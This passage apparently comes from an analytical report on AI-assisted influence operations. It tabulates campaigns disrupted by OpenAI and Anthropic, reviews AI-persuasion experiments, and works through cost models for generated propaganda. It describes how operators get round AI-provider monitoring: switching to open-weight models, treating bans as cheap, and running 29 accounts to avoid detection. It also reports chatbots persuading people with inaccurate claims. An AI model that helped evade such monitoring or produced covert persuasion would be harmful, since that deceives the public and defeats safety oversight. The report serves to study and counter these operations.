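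| STORM-2035, likely Iranian | OpenAI, June 2025 | About 12 tweets at a time | — | 150–350 views on typical tweets, no likes | One |
| Uncle Spam, Chinese | OpenAI, June 2025 | — | — | Few or no likes on most posts | Two |
| VAGue Focus, likely Chinese | OpenAI, June 2025 | — | 9 X accounts | 17,000 followers on one account, probably hijacked | Two (low) |
| High Five, Philippine | OpenAI, June 2025 | Thousands of comments | 5 TikTok channels, dozens of commenting accounts | Over 1 million views on a video, perhaps inflated; single-digit responses to comments | Two |
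| Helgoland Bite, Russian | OpenAI, June 2025 | — | 1 Telegram channel, 1 X account | Over 27,000 followers on X | Two (high) |
| Empowering Ghana | OpenAI, February 2025 | — | Accounts on 5 platforms | Low double digits on typical tweets | Two |
| Stop News, Russian | OpenAI, October 2025 | 106 videos, plus articles | Websites and social media channels | 63,300 views on one video | Two |
| Nine-emdash Line, Chinese | OpenAI, October 2025 | — | — | Little or none beyond its own accounts | Two |
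| Network of fake news sites | Anthropic, September 2026 | At least 8,913 articles | About 70 sites, over 320 X accounts | Little on most articles | Two |
| Malaysian election platform | Anthropic, September 2026 | — | About 1,000 X accounts | Millions, by the operator's own count | Two |
| Iranian exile network | Anthropic, September 2026 | — | — | Not confirmed | Two |
| Sneer Review, likely Chinese | OpenAI, June 2025 | 220 comments for one video | — | 25,000 likes on two videos, perhaps inflated | Three (low), if real |
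| Fish Food, Russian | OpenAI, February 2026 | Batches of posts | At least 6 X accounts | Over 150,000 views on one tweet | Three (high) |
| Burke Institute, Russian | OpenAI, August 2026 | — | About 12 Telegram channels, plus other accounts | 10,000–20,000 followers per channel | Three (low) |
| Iranian state institutions | Anthropic, September 2026 | — | Over 100 channels | — | Three |
| Bangladeshi fake news | Anthropic, September 2026 | 1,500 headlines, 300 stories | — | None found beyond the channels that posted it | Three |
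| Campaign for Emirati officials | Anthropic, September 2026 | — | About 300 accounts | — | Three |
| Trolling Stone, for a Russian "cult leader" | OpenAI, February 2026 | 20 posts a day ordered per account | 6 Facebook Pages, plus other accounts | Single digits on typical posts | Four (low) |
| No Bell, Russian | OpenAI, February 2026 | 53 articles under one byline | Several Facebook Pages | About 3,000 followers on one Page | Four (low) |
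| Central African radio | Anthropic, September 2026 | Daily | 1 FM station, plus Telegram channels | Daily broadcasts | Four |

Thirteen of the 22 are in Category One or Two, and none is above Category Four. Volume doesn't predict the rating. The fake news sites published nearly 9,000 articles and stayed in Category Two, while the radio operation reached Category Four with one station.

However, the companies don't seem to apply Category Three consistently. The rating requires content to cross between communities, but Anthropic gave it to the Bangladeshi operation despite finding no evidence of a wider audience beyond the accounts that posted the videos. Several of the Threes might be Twos under a stricter reading, which would make the overall record look even weaker.

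### Where the larger audiences came from

Anthropic reached the same broad conclusion as OpenAI from its own cases. Most of the content it found drew little or no authentic engagement, and the widest authentic reach came through state media, including radio and global television. This supports Nimmo's argument more than another OpenAI report would, because a different company examined mostly different operations, though it used Nimmo's scale.

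Several of the audiences existed before the operators used AI. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organization, created and funded the Central African radio station in 2017. The VAGue Focus account with 17,000 followers dates from 2014, when it tweeted for three days under another name. OpenAI doesn't explain how the largest Fish Food account got its 600,000 followers or how ChatGPT's text reached it. None of these cases shows an AI system building a large audience from nothing.

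Distribution still depends partly on labor. People may have spent years winning those followers, and an agent might eventually do the same work. But distribution also takes money and contacts. A Fish Food user asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services that Rybar could sell, including paid articles in French-language media and a network of accounts to amplify messages. Other plans for Africa involved local agents and large public events, and the most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. These were sales proposals, and OpenAI found no matching activity on the ground, but they suggest that Rybar expected clients to pay for more than writing.

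AI can sometimes help with credibility too. The Iranian exile network had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy the style and hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realize they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The operation also sent a made-up news headline to more than 30 people at once. It didn't need to build an audience for these messages because it used the trust the activist had already earned. A person could have done the same, but keeping up so many conversations in someone else's voice would have been much harder.

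### Whether these operations are a fair test

One objection to this view is that AI companies often stop operations early, so an operation may have few readers simply because it is new. Anthropic says it stopped several before they could find an audience, and OpenAI thought Sneer Review was in its infancy.

This probably explains some of the low figures, but not all of them. Banning someone from ChatGPT doesn't remove their social media accounts. The news site Philstar.com found part of the Nine-emdash Line network still operating on X after OpenAI's ban. Some operations have also had more time to build an audience. OpenAI first disrupted STORM-2035 in August 2024 and exposed Stop News that October. Both came back, but in 2025 STORM-2035's typical tweets got no likes, and the main Stop News account on X had only 172 followers. Earlier bans may have set both back, so these figures may understate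 what an undisturbed operation would achieve.

Social media companies can also cut off an operation's reach by removing its accounts. The user who reported on the campaign against Japan's Sanae Takaichi claimed that platforms had removed almost 200 of its accounts in the first few days. If that is true, enforcement partly explains the campaign's tiny audience. Nimmo warned in 2024 that operations can fail for years and then suddenly break out if nobody is watching, so low reach today is weak evidence that an operation will stay harmless.

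The companies may also be catching the least competent operators. Nine-emdash Line's accounts were easy to identify because it reused images and videos from past operations and often kept default account names. A more careful group might hide better and also write more persuasively. But operations that reach many people can also be overrepresented among those caught, because journalists and platforms have more chances to notice them. AI companies also catch some operators through what they ask a model to do, which has little to do with how many people later see the posts. Without a count of undetected operations, there is no good way to tell which effect is larger.

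Other operators may not need real readers, because their clients pay for activity. The instructions for Trolling Stone required daily progress reports and 20 posts a day from each account. OpenAI thought the operation was designed to create the appearance of engagement. The group behind Empowering Ghana mostly used ChatGPT to comment on its own posts. The Malaysian platform had a setting for how many artificial views each target should receive, and Anthropic saw a request for one million views on the prime minister's account. AI can save such contractors a great deal of labor even if nobody is persuaded.

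The operators of High Five, who were connected to a marketing company, wanted to inundate the comment sections of Philippine news outlets on Facebook, a goal that depended on volume. They generated several hundred comments for one post by the broadcaster ABS-CBN News, but the post received about 23,000 in total. Ten times as many comments would have made a visible difference, and ChatGPT could easily have written them. The operators would still have needed enough accounts to post them.

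## The view that labor was never the main limit on influence

Some researchers think the main limit on influence has always been the audience. Even when an operation has all the accounts it needs and its posts reach people, they may scroll past the posts or read them and keep the same opinions. People pay limited attention to politics and seldom change their minds about it, so an operation that replaced its staff with free software would post more but have about as much influence as before.

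### Production, persuasion and power

Renée DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but treats their influence on public opinion as an open question. The three words in her title help separate results that are often confused. Production is output, such as posts and videos. Persuasion is a change in what someone thinks. Power is the ability to get a political outcome, which sometimes takes very little persuasion. For example, officials who believe the public is angry may act on that belief even if it is wrong.

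Labor limited production at the IRA, but it is much less clear whether it limited persuasion. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argued that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. False content was already plentiful, and most people saw little of it because they weren't looking for it, so a larger supply would meet the same small demand. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the paper, *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown*, adds that higher quality can work against a producer who wants to look authentic, and that personalized messages have little effect on most recipients because they don't pay attention to them.

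The three researchers also considered it unproven that AI would write more persuasive content. Experiments have since shown that it can. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, accepts that models have become very good at persuasion but still thinks it may be hard to turn that ability into influence outside a study. The researchers' argument about attention, by contrast, has held up.

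An operation can sometimes win attention without much labor. Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University tracked 11 invented stories about Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelenskyy from a Russian campaign known as Storm-1516. In the interview *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Linvill says that each story made up, on average, about 8 percent of all talk about Zelenskyy on X in the following week. The stories' share was easy to measure because, for instance, hardly anyone had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before one story claimed that his wife had spent a million dollars on the company's jewelry.

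Counting messages doesn't show how many people believed a story, since people mocking it have to name Cartier too. The researchers also picked well-documented stories, which had probably spread better than most. But Linvill thinks the aim was to change what people talk about, and policymakers may take that talk for public opinion. Eleven stories in a year and a half is very little writing, so the case is good evidence that labor didn't limit this campaign's production of ideas, though the campaign relied on influencers to spread them.

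### The 2016 exposure study

The best evidence on persuasion by mass posting comes from Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*. They surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again before the November election, collected the posts in each person's feed, and learned afterwards how each had voted. They could then check whether people with more Russian posts in their feeds changed their views more than others did.

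They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and people's positions on eight issues, how far apart people thought the candidates were, or voting. Their model predicted that exposure would change Donald Trump's vote by −0.18 percentage points compared with no exposure, with a 90 percent interval from −1.15 to 0.78.

Russian posts were a small part of respondents' feeds. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent could have seen four Russian posts a day, though the median was zero, along with 106 posts from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote for Trump, got about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents.

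One percent of the Russian accounts supplied 89 percent of the Russian content in these feeds, so a hundred extra workers running typical accounts would have added almost nothing. They might have produced another of the rare successful accounts, but the study can't show how likely that was.

The estimates behind this null result depend heavily on about 15 people, the one percent of respondents who accounted for 70 percent of exposures. Most of them were on the same political side. For all but one of 18 measures of issue positions and perceived polarization, Eady and colleagues could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations, but they may have missed smaller ones. The data are observational and cover only Twitter. They also leave out the hacked emails and the effects of the public argument about Russian interference, which may have mattered more than the posts.

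### Experiments with persuasive chatbots

The study also didn't test operators arguing with one person at a time. Language models have made such exchanges cheap, and the results of these exchanges are the strongest evidence against the view that people are too hard to persuade for influence operations to have much effect.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after, and their ratings were compared with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. In the average condition, opinions moved 9.4 points toward the side the model argued. The paper estimates that the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinions 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who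 disagreed at the start. In the part of the study that followed up a month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained.

| What changed | Added effect on opinion |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power used in training | 1.6 points |
| A later version of GPT-4o, with different final training | 3.5 points |
| A second model choosing the most persuasive reply, with open-weight models | 2.3 points |
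| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 points |

The small gain from personal information counts against the view that AI will succeed mainly by tailoring its arguments. Models did better by packing in checkable claims, whether or not the claims were true. In the most persuasive conditions, about 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average. When a second model chose its replies, a small open-weight model became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so an operator wouldn't need a leading company's product.

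Lin, Czarnek and colleagues also found effects on voters. Before the 2024 American election, about 2,300 people talked with a chatbot that supported Harris or Trump. The Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and the Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him. In Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118), voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved by around 10 points. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that these effects were several times larger than those of typical political advertisements.

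*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people in 18,978 conversations. AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. Its advantage over the debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. On platforms where people expect short replies, AI may therefore be no more persuasive than an expert, but an operation would no longer have to find and pay experts.

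In a follow-up 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An operation that wanted lasting change would probably have to keep returning to the same people, which used to require a large staff.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured behavior among 14,779 British adults. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed a real petition, with their name and email address, by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The effect was concentrated among people who already sympathized with the cause. This weakens the argument that the IRA wasted its effort on strong Republicans, because supporters can still be moved to act. The 2016 study's broadest measure of voting counted people who stayed home, so it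 would have picked up some of that effect, but it would have missed donations and attendance at rallies.

### The undisclosed test on Reddit

All these participants had signed up for a study. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI-written arguments on people who hadn't. They used r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view.

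Language models wrote the comments in three ways. One version used only the post. Another also used a model's guesses about the poster's age, gender, politics and other traits, based on that person's past posts. The third was trained on comments that had won deltas. The researchers still reviewed each comment before it appeared.

They claimed in a draft paper that 18 percent of the personalized comments, 17 percent of the generic ones and 9 percent of those from the third version won a delta. The human rate was about 3 percent. Personal information again seems to have added little.

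The researchers did not get consent from the forum's users and broke its rule against undisclosed AI. Some of their accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor, or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A university ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. After the forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, the university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team agreed not to publish.

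The figures have therefore never been peer reviewed and deserve much less weight than the published experiments. Readers also award deltas publicly and soon after reading a comment, so a delta doesn't measure what they believe a month later. One strength of the evidence is that nobody paid these readers to read the comments. But they had asked strangers to argue with them, which makes them about the easiest audience an operation could find.

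### Mass posting and individual conversation

The null result from 2016 and the large effects from chatbots are consistent. The IRA posted to everyone at once, which was cheap even with human staff, and apparently changed few minds. Nobody had tried holding long individual conversations with a large part of an electorate, because that would have taken too many staff hours.

The median conversation in the first debating experiment lasted 14 minutes, so a million of them would take about 233,000 hours. The ninety people on the IRA's American desk, working twelve-hour shifts and handling one conversation at a time, would have needed about seven months without a day off. Their wages for that period would have been under $1.4 million, which the IRA's backers could afford. But a million people is only 0.4 percent of American adults, and ten million conversations would have taken nearly six years.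 The desk would also have needed people who could argue well in English, and the IRA had trouble finding them.

This supports the idea that labor kept operations from trying something that works. But one result from the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggests otherwise. Participants who only read a 200-word message written by AI changed their opinions by about 7 points, and a conversation added only 3 to 4 points more. If a short message can do that when people are paid to read it, the IRA's posts may have failed mainly because few people read them with any care. Conversations with strangers would have the same problem.

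Participants in these experiments could leave after two exchanges for the same fee, but they averaged seven. That suggests people will continue a political conversation once they are in one. It is much weaker evidence of how many would answer an unknown account in everyday life.

Whether labor was the limit depends on the reply rate. Suppose an operation approaches a million strangers and 2 percent reply. The IRA's desk could have handled those 20,000 conversations in less than a week, so at reply rates this low AI mostly saves a small amount of staff time. If each conversation moved an opinion by 10 points, the average change among everyone approached would be 0.2 points, and most of it would fade within months. If half of the strangers replied, human staff would have needed more than three months, and AI would make a real difference.

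*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) is the closest test of this outside a survey. The researchers gave 3,160 registered voters a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, some of the chatbots argued against their user's view of a universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the shift was about 1 percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero. Other participants had one openly persuasive conversation at the end, which moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

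Forty percent of the first group never encountered the subject, although the researchers paid participants to hold ten conversations a week and added features that encouraged talk about the economy. Even people who got the message moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations, so attention can't fully explain the gap. A passing remark is probably much weaker than a full argument. Part of the gap also comes from timing, since the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, before it could fade.

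Velez and colleagues tested what a chatbot's owner could do to its users. An influence operation faces a different problem, because a fake account has no users who come back every day. But unlike the chatbot, a fake account can look for people who are already arguing about politics, or use someone else's relationships, as an Iranian operation did when it impersonated an activist.

Tadepalli argues that if AI persuasion worked in the real world, there should be signs of it by now, because every campaign and intelligence agency can get the technology. The lack of such signs is reasonable evidence against very large effects, but weaker evidence against modest ones, since private conversations leave little for outsiders to find and almost nobody measures their results. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also doubts that AI's advantage in the lab carries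 over to the real world, but thinks people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity.

### A study that would settle it

A decisive experiment would have to test whether people engage without being paid to, a step that survey experiments skip. Researchers could recruit a large panel of social media users who agree, months in advance, that some accounts they meet may be artificial and may try to persuade them. Participants would not be paid for replying. Researchers would randomly assign them to four groups: one that gets no contact, one that sees persuasive posts in its feed, one that hears from accounts run by trained people, and one that hears from accounts run by AI.

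The researchers would record how many people replied and how long they kept talking, then measure everyone's opinions several months later in a survey that seemed unrelated. They would have to count everyone approached, including those who never replied. They should also vary the number of human staff. If doubling the staff nearly doubled the change in opinion, labor was the limit, and AI should increase the change further. If most people ignored both the human and AI accounts, the limit was attention. If many people had long conversations but showed no lasting change in opinion, that would suggest the limit was persuadability.

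Consent would make participants warier than real targets, so the study might somewhat underestimate the effect. It would also have to be very large. With opinions on a 100-point scale and a typical unexplained variation of 15 points, detecting an average change of 1 point takes about 3,500 people per group, and detecting the 0.2-point change in the example above takes nearly 90,000 per group.

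## What content costs with and without people

Under all three views, language models can write an operation's posts, but none of the views settles whether a person still has to read each post before it goes out. Most of the cost depends on this, because generating a post is now almost free while reading one still takes somebody's time.

### Musser's cost model

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) provides the standard method for estimating these costs. Musser knew of only one earlier public attempt, which dealt mainly with faked images and audio. Its cost model covers short social media posts but leaves out accounts and distribution, which Musser notes may cost more than the content.

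It compares three ways of producing a post:

- A person writes it, at a cost of *w*/*L*, the hourly wage divided by the number of posts written per hour.
- A language model writes it and nobody checks it, at a cost of *IC*, the price of generating one draft.
- A language model writes drafts and a person approves or rejects them, at a cost of (*w*/(*αL*) + *IC*)/*p*.

In the last formula, *α* is how many times faster a person can review a draft than write a post, and *p* is the share of drafts that are usable as is or after a light edit. Dividing by *p* adds the cost of drafts that the reviewer reads and rejects.

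| Variable | Meaning | Range | Where the range comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w* | Hourly wage | $1.41–$9.53 | IRA job advertisements and budget, and a 2022 job offer from Cyber Front Z, an apparently related Russian group |
| *L* | Posts written per hour | 5–25 | Quotas at the same two organizations |
| *α* | Speed of reviewing compared with writing | 2–10 | Studies of programmers using AI suggestions |
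| *IC* | Cost of generating one draft | $0.0006–$0.024 | 2023 prices, with an allowance for operators running their own model |
| *p* | Share of drafts that are usable | 0–1 | Left open |
| *λ* | Chance that the AI company detects misuse, per draft | 0–1 | Left open |
| *P* | Cost of each detection | 0.5–2 hours' wages | Musser's guess, "perhaps generously" |
| *FC* | Fixed cost of preparing a model | Varies | Published training costs |

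Because generating drafts costs so little, having a person review a model's drafts is cheaper than having a person write roughly whenever *α*, the speed of reviewing relative to writing, is greater than 1/*p*, where *p* is the share of drafts that are usable. If reviewing is four times as fast as writing, more than about one draft in four must be usable.

Musser ran the model with 10,000 random combinations of values from these ranges. A post written by a person cost $0.44 on average. The team became cheaper once about 25 percent of drafts were usable, with a 95 percent interval from 12 to 51 percent. If 75 percent were usable, an operation posting ten million times would save about $3 million of the $4.4 million it would have paid writers, though the interval for the savings ran from $430,000 to $9.4 million. Musser estimates from Twitter's published data that the accounts linked to each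 of Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had posted more than ten million times by the end of 2021.

Models could probably reach that threshold even then. In an experiment Musser cites, 16 of 18 propaganda articles written by GPT-3 made their intended point, which would put *p* at 89 percent, though by a fairly low standard.

The weakest input is *α*, which causes nearly all the uncertainty in the 25 percent figure. Checking whether a suggested line of code works is a different task from checking whether a tweet sounds like a Texan wrote it. The lower figure for *L* also looks too low because it counts only the tweets in the IRA's daily quota. With comments and Facebook posts included, a worker who met the quota produced about ten items an hour. Human posts were therefore probably cheaper than Musser's highest estimates, and the possible savings smaller.

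### Why monitoring adds little to the cost

In Musser's model, an AI company that monitors its customers and bans operators adds *Pλ* to the expected cost of each draft, where *P* is the cost of being detected and *λ* is the chance of detection per draft. Each detection costs the operator only about $7 on average, since a worker can open another account. If the operator's only alternative is to pay writers, and 75 percent of drafts are usable, the company would have to detect misuse about once in every 25 drafts before using the company's model stopped being worthwhile.

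An open-weight model gives the operator another alternative. If *p*₁ is the usable share of drafts from the monitored model and *p*₂ the share from the open one, the operator should stay with the monitored model only while

*Pλ* < (*w*/(*αL*) + *IC*) × (*p*₁ − *p*₂)/*p*₂

When the two models are equally good, switching to the open model costs nothing, so any monitoring pushes the operator to switch. When the open model is 90 percent as reliable and both produce usable drafts more than half the time, Musser finds that even ideal monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of a campaign of ten million posts. The paper also gives $740,000 for the case where the models' drafts are usable 75 and 70 percent of the time, but that seems to be a mistake, because its own equation gives about $100,000 at average values.

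Musser's results also suggest that operators have little reason to train their own models from scratch. Adapting an open model for $600 would become cheaper than using a monitored model of similar quality after about 130,000 posts, if the monitored model's provider detected misuse once in every thousand drafts. Training a new model for $4.6 million would pay off only after about 410 million posts.

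Refusals could raise costs too, by lowering *p*. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models released between 2019 and 2024 with requests for false stories about British politicians and voting rules. Most of the models complied without special prompting. In experiments with 2,340 people, readers took text from two of the models, the open-weight Llama 3 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, for human more often than they did text written by people. An operator who used an open-weight model to avoid monitoring in 2024 therefore gave up little or nothing in how human the text seemed.

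### The same calculation at 2026 prices

Musser's prices are now out of date. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. In 2023 OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens for GPT-4's output. In autumn 2026 its best model, GPT-6 Astra, cost nearly as much, at $50, but the cheapest GPT-6 model cost $0.50, 1/120 of GPT-4's price.

The table below assumes 500 tokens of instructions and a 40-token post, the length Musser used. Its prices come from OpenAI, Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) and, for an open-weight model run by an outside host, Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*.

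| Writer | Price per million tokens, in and out | One post | Ten million posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 and $0.50 | $0.00007 | $700 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 and $5 | $0.0007 | $7,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.32 and $3.96 | $0.0008 | $8,200 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 and $10 | $0.0014 | $14,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 and $50 | $0.007 | $70,000 |
| A person, at Musser's average | — | $0.44 | $4.4 million |

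Providers also charge for the reasoning that some models do before they answer, which could multiply these figures several times. But Anthropic halves its prices for batch work that can wait.

Cheaper generation hardly changes Musser's results. At DeepSeek's price, with wages and speeds unchanged, a person reviewing a model's drafts becomes cheaper than a writer when about 20 percent of the drafts are usable, down from 25 percent. If 75 percent are usable, the saving on ten million posts rises by only about $150,000. Even if the model were free and every draft were usable, the saving would be around 80 percent, because someone would still be paid to read the drafts.

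By the same arithmetic, recent changes in model prices are unimportant to operators. OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest GPT-5.6 model by about 80 percent in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). In August, DeepSeek raised its peak price for V4-Pro from $0.87 to $3.96 per million tokens, according to Fortune's *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (2026). Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, noted that Google had scheduled a doubling of prices for two Gemini 4 models on December 1. Even after DeepSeek's increase, a 40-token post costs less than a fiftieth of a cent to write.

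### When it pays to skip review

An example with invented but plausible numbers shows how much the cost of generated posts depends on human review. Suppose a writer earns $10 an hour and produces five posts an hour, so each post costs $2.00. A reviewer on the same wage checks 40 drafts an hour, at $0.25 each, and each draft costs $0.001 to generate.

| Share of drafts usable | Cost per usable post, with review | Cost per usable post, without review |
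|---|---|---|
| 25% | $1.00 | $0.004 |
| 50% | $0.50 | $0.002 |
| 90% | $0.28 | $0.0011 |

Review makes up more than 99 percent of the cost in the middle column. If 90 percent of drafts are usable, one reviewer can approve 36 posts an hour, about seven times what a writer produces. A campaign of a million posts a month would still need well over a hundred full-time reviewers. Skipping review would eliminate this labor, but the campaign's accounts would also publish the unusable drafts.

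Whether skipping review saves money depends on how much damage a bad draft does, which Musser's model doesn't cover. If *h* is the share of drafts that would do real harm if published, and *H* is the average cost of that harm, skipping review pays when *h* × *H* is less than the $0.25 that review costs. The break-even value of *H* is $2.50 if one draft in ten is harmful, and $250 if one in a thousand is. The case for review therefore weakens as models produce fewer harmful drafts, even if they never stop producing them entirely.

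An operator could also have a second model check each draft for a fraction of a cent. This would probably catch many obvious mistakes, but it may miss errors that both models tend to make.

Operators don't always choose the cheapest method. Musser points out that a propaganda department whose budget depends on its headcount may have a reason to keep its writers, while private firms face more pressure to cut costs. In 2023 Musser expected most campaigns to keep a human reviewer, except perhaps those meant only to distract people, where the quality of each post matters little.

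### A Russian site before and after it adopted AI

The best evidence on what happened when a real operation switched to AI comes from DC Weekly, a Russian campaign's website that posed as an American news outlet. For *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) collected 22,889 articles the site published between April and November 2023. Until September 20, the site copied its articles almost word for word, mostly from The Gateway Pundit, a hard-right American site, and the Russian state broadcaster RT. From then on it used an OpenAI model to rewrite stories, many of them from Fox News and Russian state media.

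Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. This estimate is cautious because Wack and colleagues excluded the two months before the switch to AI, when output had dropped sharply, and used the busier months before that as the baseline. The range of subjects also widened. The average score on a standard measure of how many topics an article mixes rose from 0.29 to 0.45.

To test persuasion, the researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from each period, and asked how far they agreed with each article's main claim. Both sets raised agreement well above the level among people who hadn't read the article. The older articles did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and readers found the website equally credible with either set.

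This is good evidence that the rewriting did not make the articles much less persuasive. The comparison is also fairly demanding, since professional partisan writers wrote the older texts, not trolls working in a second language. But with ten articles from each period, a modest difference in persuasiveness could have gone undetected.

The rise in output is weaker evidence about labor than it seems, because nobody outside the operation knows how many people ran the site before or after the switch. Extra staff could account for some of the increase. The site also had hardly any writing costs to save, because it had been copying articles. Musser's comparison with a paid writer doesn't apply to an operator who is willing to steal. The Burke Institute campaign was still copying articles in 2026, although its operators had ChatGPT. AI let DC Weekly publish text that a search engine couldn't match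 to its source, and add a slant to mainstream news that lacked one.

AI may also have taken over some of an editor's work. A few articles included a score for the original story and an explanation of why it mattered. A Fox News report on alleged abuses at the IRS, for example, scored 75. Wack and colleagues presume that the operators used these scores to choose stories, either automatically or as a guide.

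The rewritten news was probably a backdrop for more than a dozen invented stories, which were the site's main value to the campaign. Most were about Ukrainian corruption, and Wack and colleagues describe them as carefully crafted. One claimed that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts, and members of the US Congress repeated it. An operation like this can put its human effort into a dozen stories and publish thousands of others without reading them.

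### Two operations that left the work to software

By 2026 at least two operations had automated most of the steps from prompt to publication. Anthropic traced the larger one to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The operation used Claude to fill about 70 fake local news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, aimed mainly at the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Some articles were original, and others were slanted rewrites of real journalism. The network's politics seemed to depend on who was paying, and it sometimes rewrote one story in opposite political directions for different audiences.

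Every request to Claude specified the same format, so software could put the result straight onto a website. Anthropic doesn't mention anyone checking the articles first. If each article took 2,000 tokens of instructions and source material and 1,000 tokens of output, all 8,913 would cost about $62 with Claude Haiku 4.5, or $312 with the larger Opus 5, at August 2026 prices. Williams and colleagues cite a Chinese content service that charges about $15 an article. At that rate, the same number would cost about $134,000, before any extra charge for working in 20 languages.

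Only 318 of the articles, or 3.6 percent, were about Congo, although Anthropic found signs that one or more customers had an interest in the country's conflict with Rwanda. Much of the rest may have been meant to make the sites look like real newsrooms and raise their search rankings, as the rewritten news did for DC Weekly. If so, the client's message was a small part of the output, and one person could have checked that part in a few days.

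One person in Gaibandha, a rural district of Bangladesh, ran the second operation, inventing news in Bengali that favored the Awami League, which lost power in 2024. A program prompted Claude for batches of 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 descriptions of pictures for another AI model to generate. Other software turned the results into videos and scheduled their release well in advance. Anthropic found at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or about 100 batches. Even at 10,000 tokens a batch, writing them with Haiku would have cost about $5.

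Anthropic calls the operation semi-autonomous, with minimal human oversight after setup. The operator wanted stories that were "hot and aggressive" and simple enough for villagers with little schooling. Nearly every draft meets that standard, and factual errors don't matter because the stories are false anyway. The operator used 29 Claude accounts to avoid limits and detection, which fits Musser's assumption that being caught is more a nuisance than a deterrent.

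Both cases show that an operation can publish in volume with almost nobody reviewing the output first. Neither Musser's main scenario nor the IRA's room of reviewers would have suggested this. The cases are much weaker evidence that unreviewed content works, because neither operation is known to have attracted much of an audience, though an editor might not have changed that.

### What unread output gives away

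Operators who skip review publish mistakes that a human reviewer would have caught. DC Weekly published some of the notes its model had attached to articles, including one saying the text "favors Republicans and Trump while portraying Democrats and Biden in a negative light". On the first day of its switch to AI, it published a statement that GPT-3 had generated an article and that the views in it might not be those of Fox News. Musser mentions networks of Twitter accounts that posted ChatGPT's standard refusal message. The Decoder, a German site that covers AI, described similar mistakes in operations that OpenAI exposed in 2024, along with wrong captions and mixed-up topics.

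Some errors arise as text passes between models. Operators of the Russian "Stop News" campaign had ChatGPT write a video script in Russian, cut it into two-sentence pieces, turn each piece into a prompt for a video model, and translate the whole script into French. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) points to a caption in one finished video that reads "ces" where ChatGPT had correctly written "ses". Other software probably transcribed the caption from the soundtrack. The operation still needed staff to move text between tools, but apparently nobody proofread the captions in French, the language of its audience.

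These mistakes seem to have harmed operators fairly little. The notes on DC Weekly helped researchers date its use of AI and read its instructions, but Wack and colleagues don't say that the notes led to its exposure. After the BBC and Clemson University exposed the site in December 2023, several similar ones appeared within months. A French viewer who noticed the wrong "ces" would probably have taken it for an ordinary spelling mistake. No study has measured how many readers notice a leaked instruction or what they do next.

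Repetition may be the more damaging error. On September 11, 2025, the French network's sites published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes, which Anthropic treated as a sign of coordination. Each article may have read well on its own, so a reviewer checking them one at a time could easily have missed the repetition.

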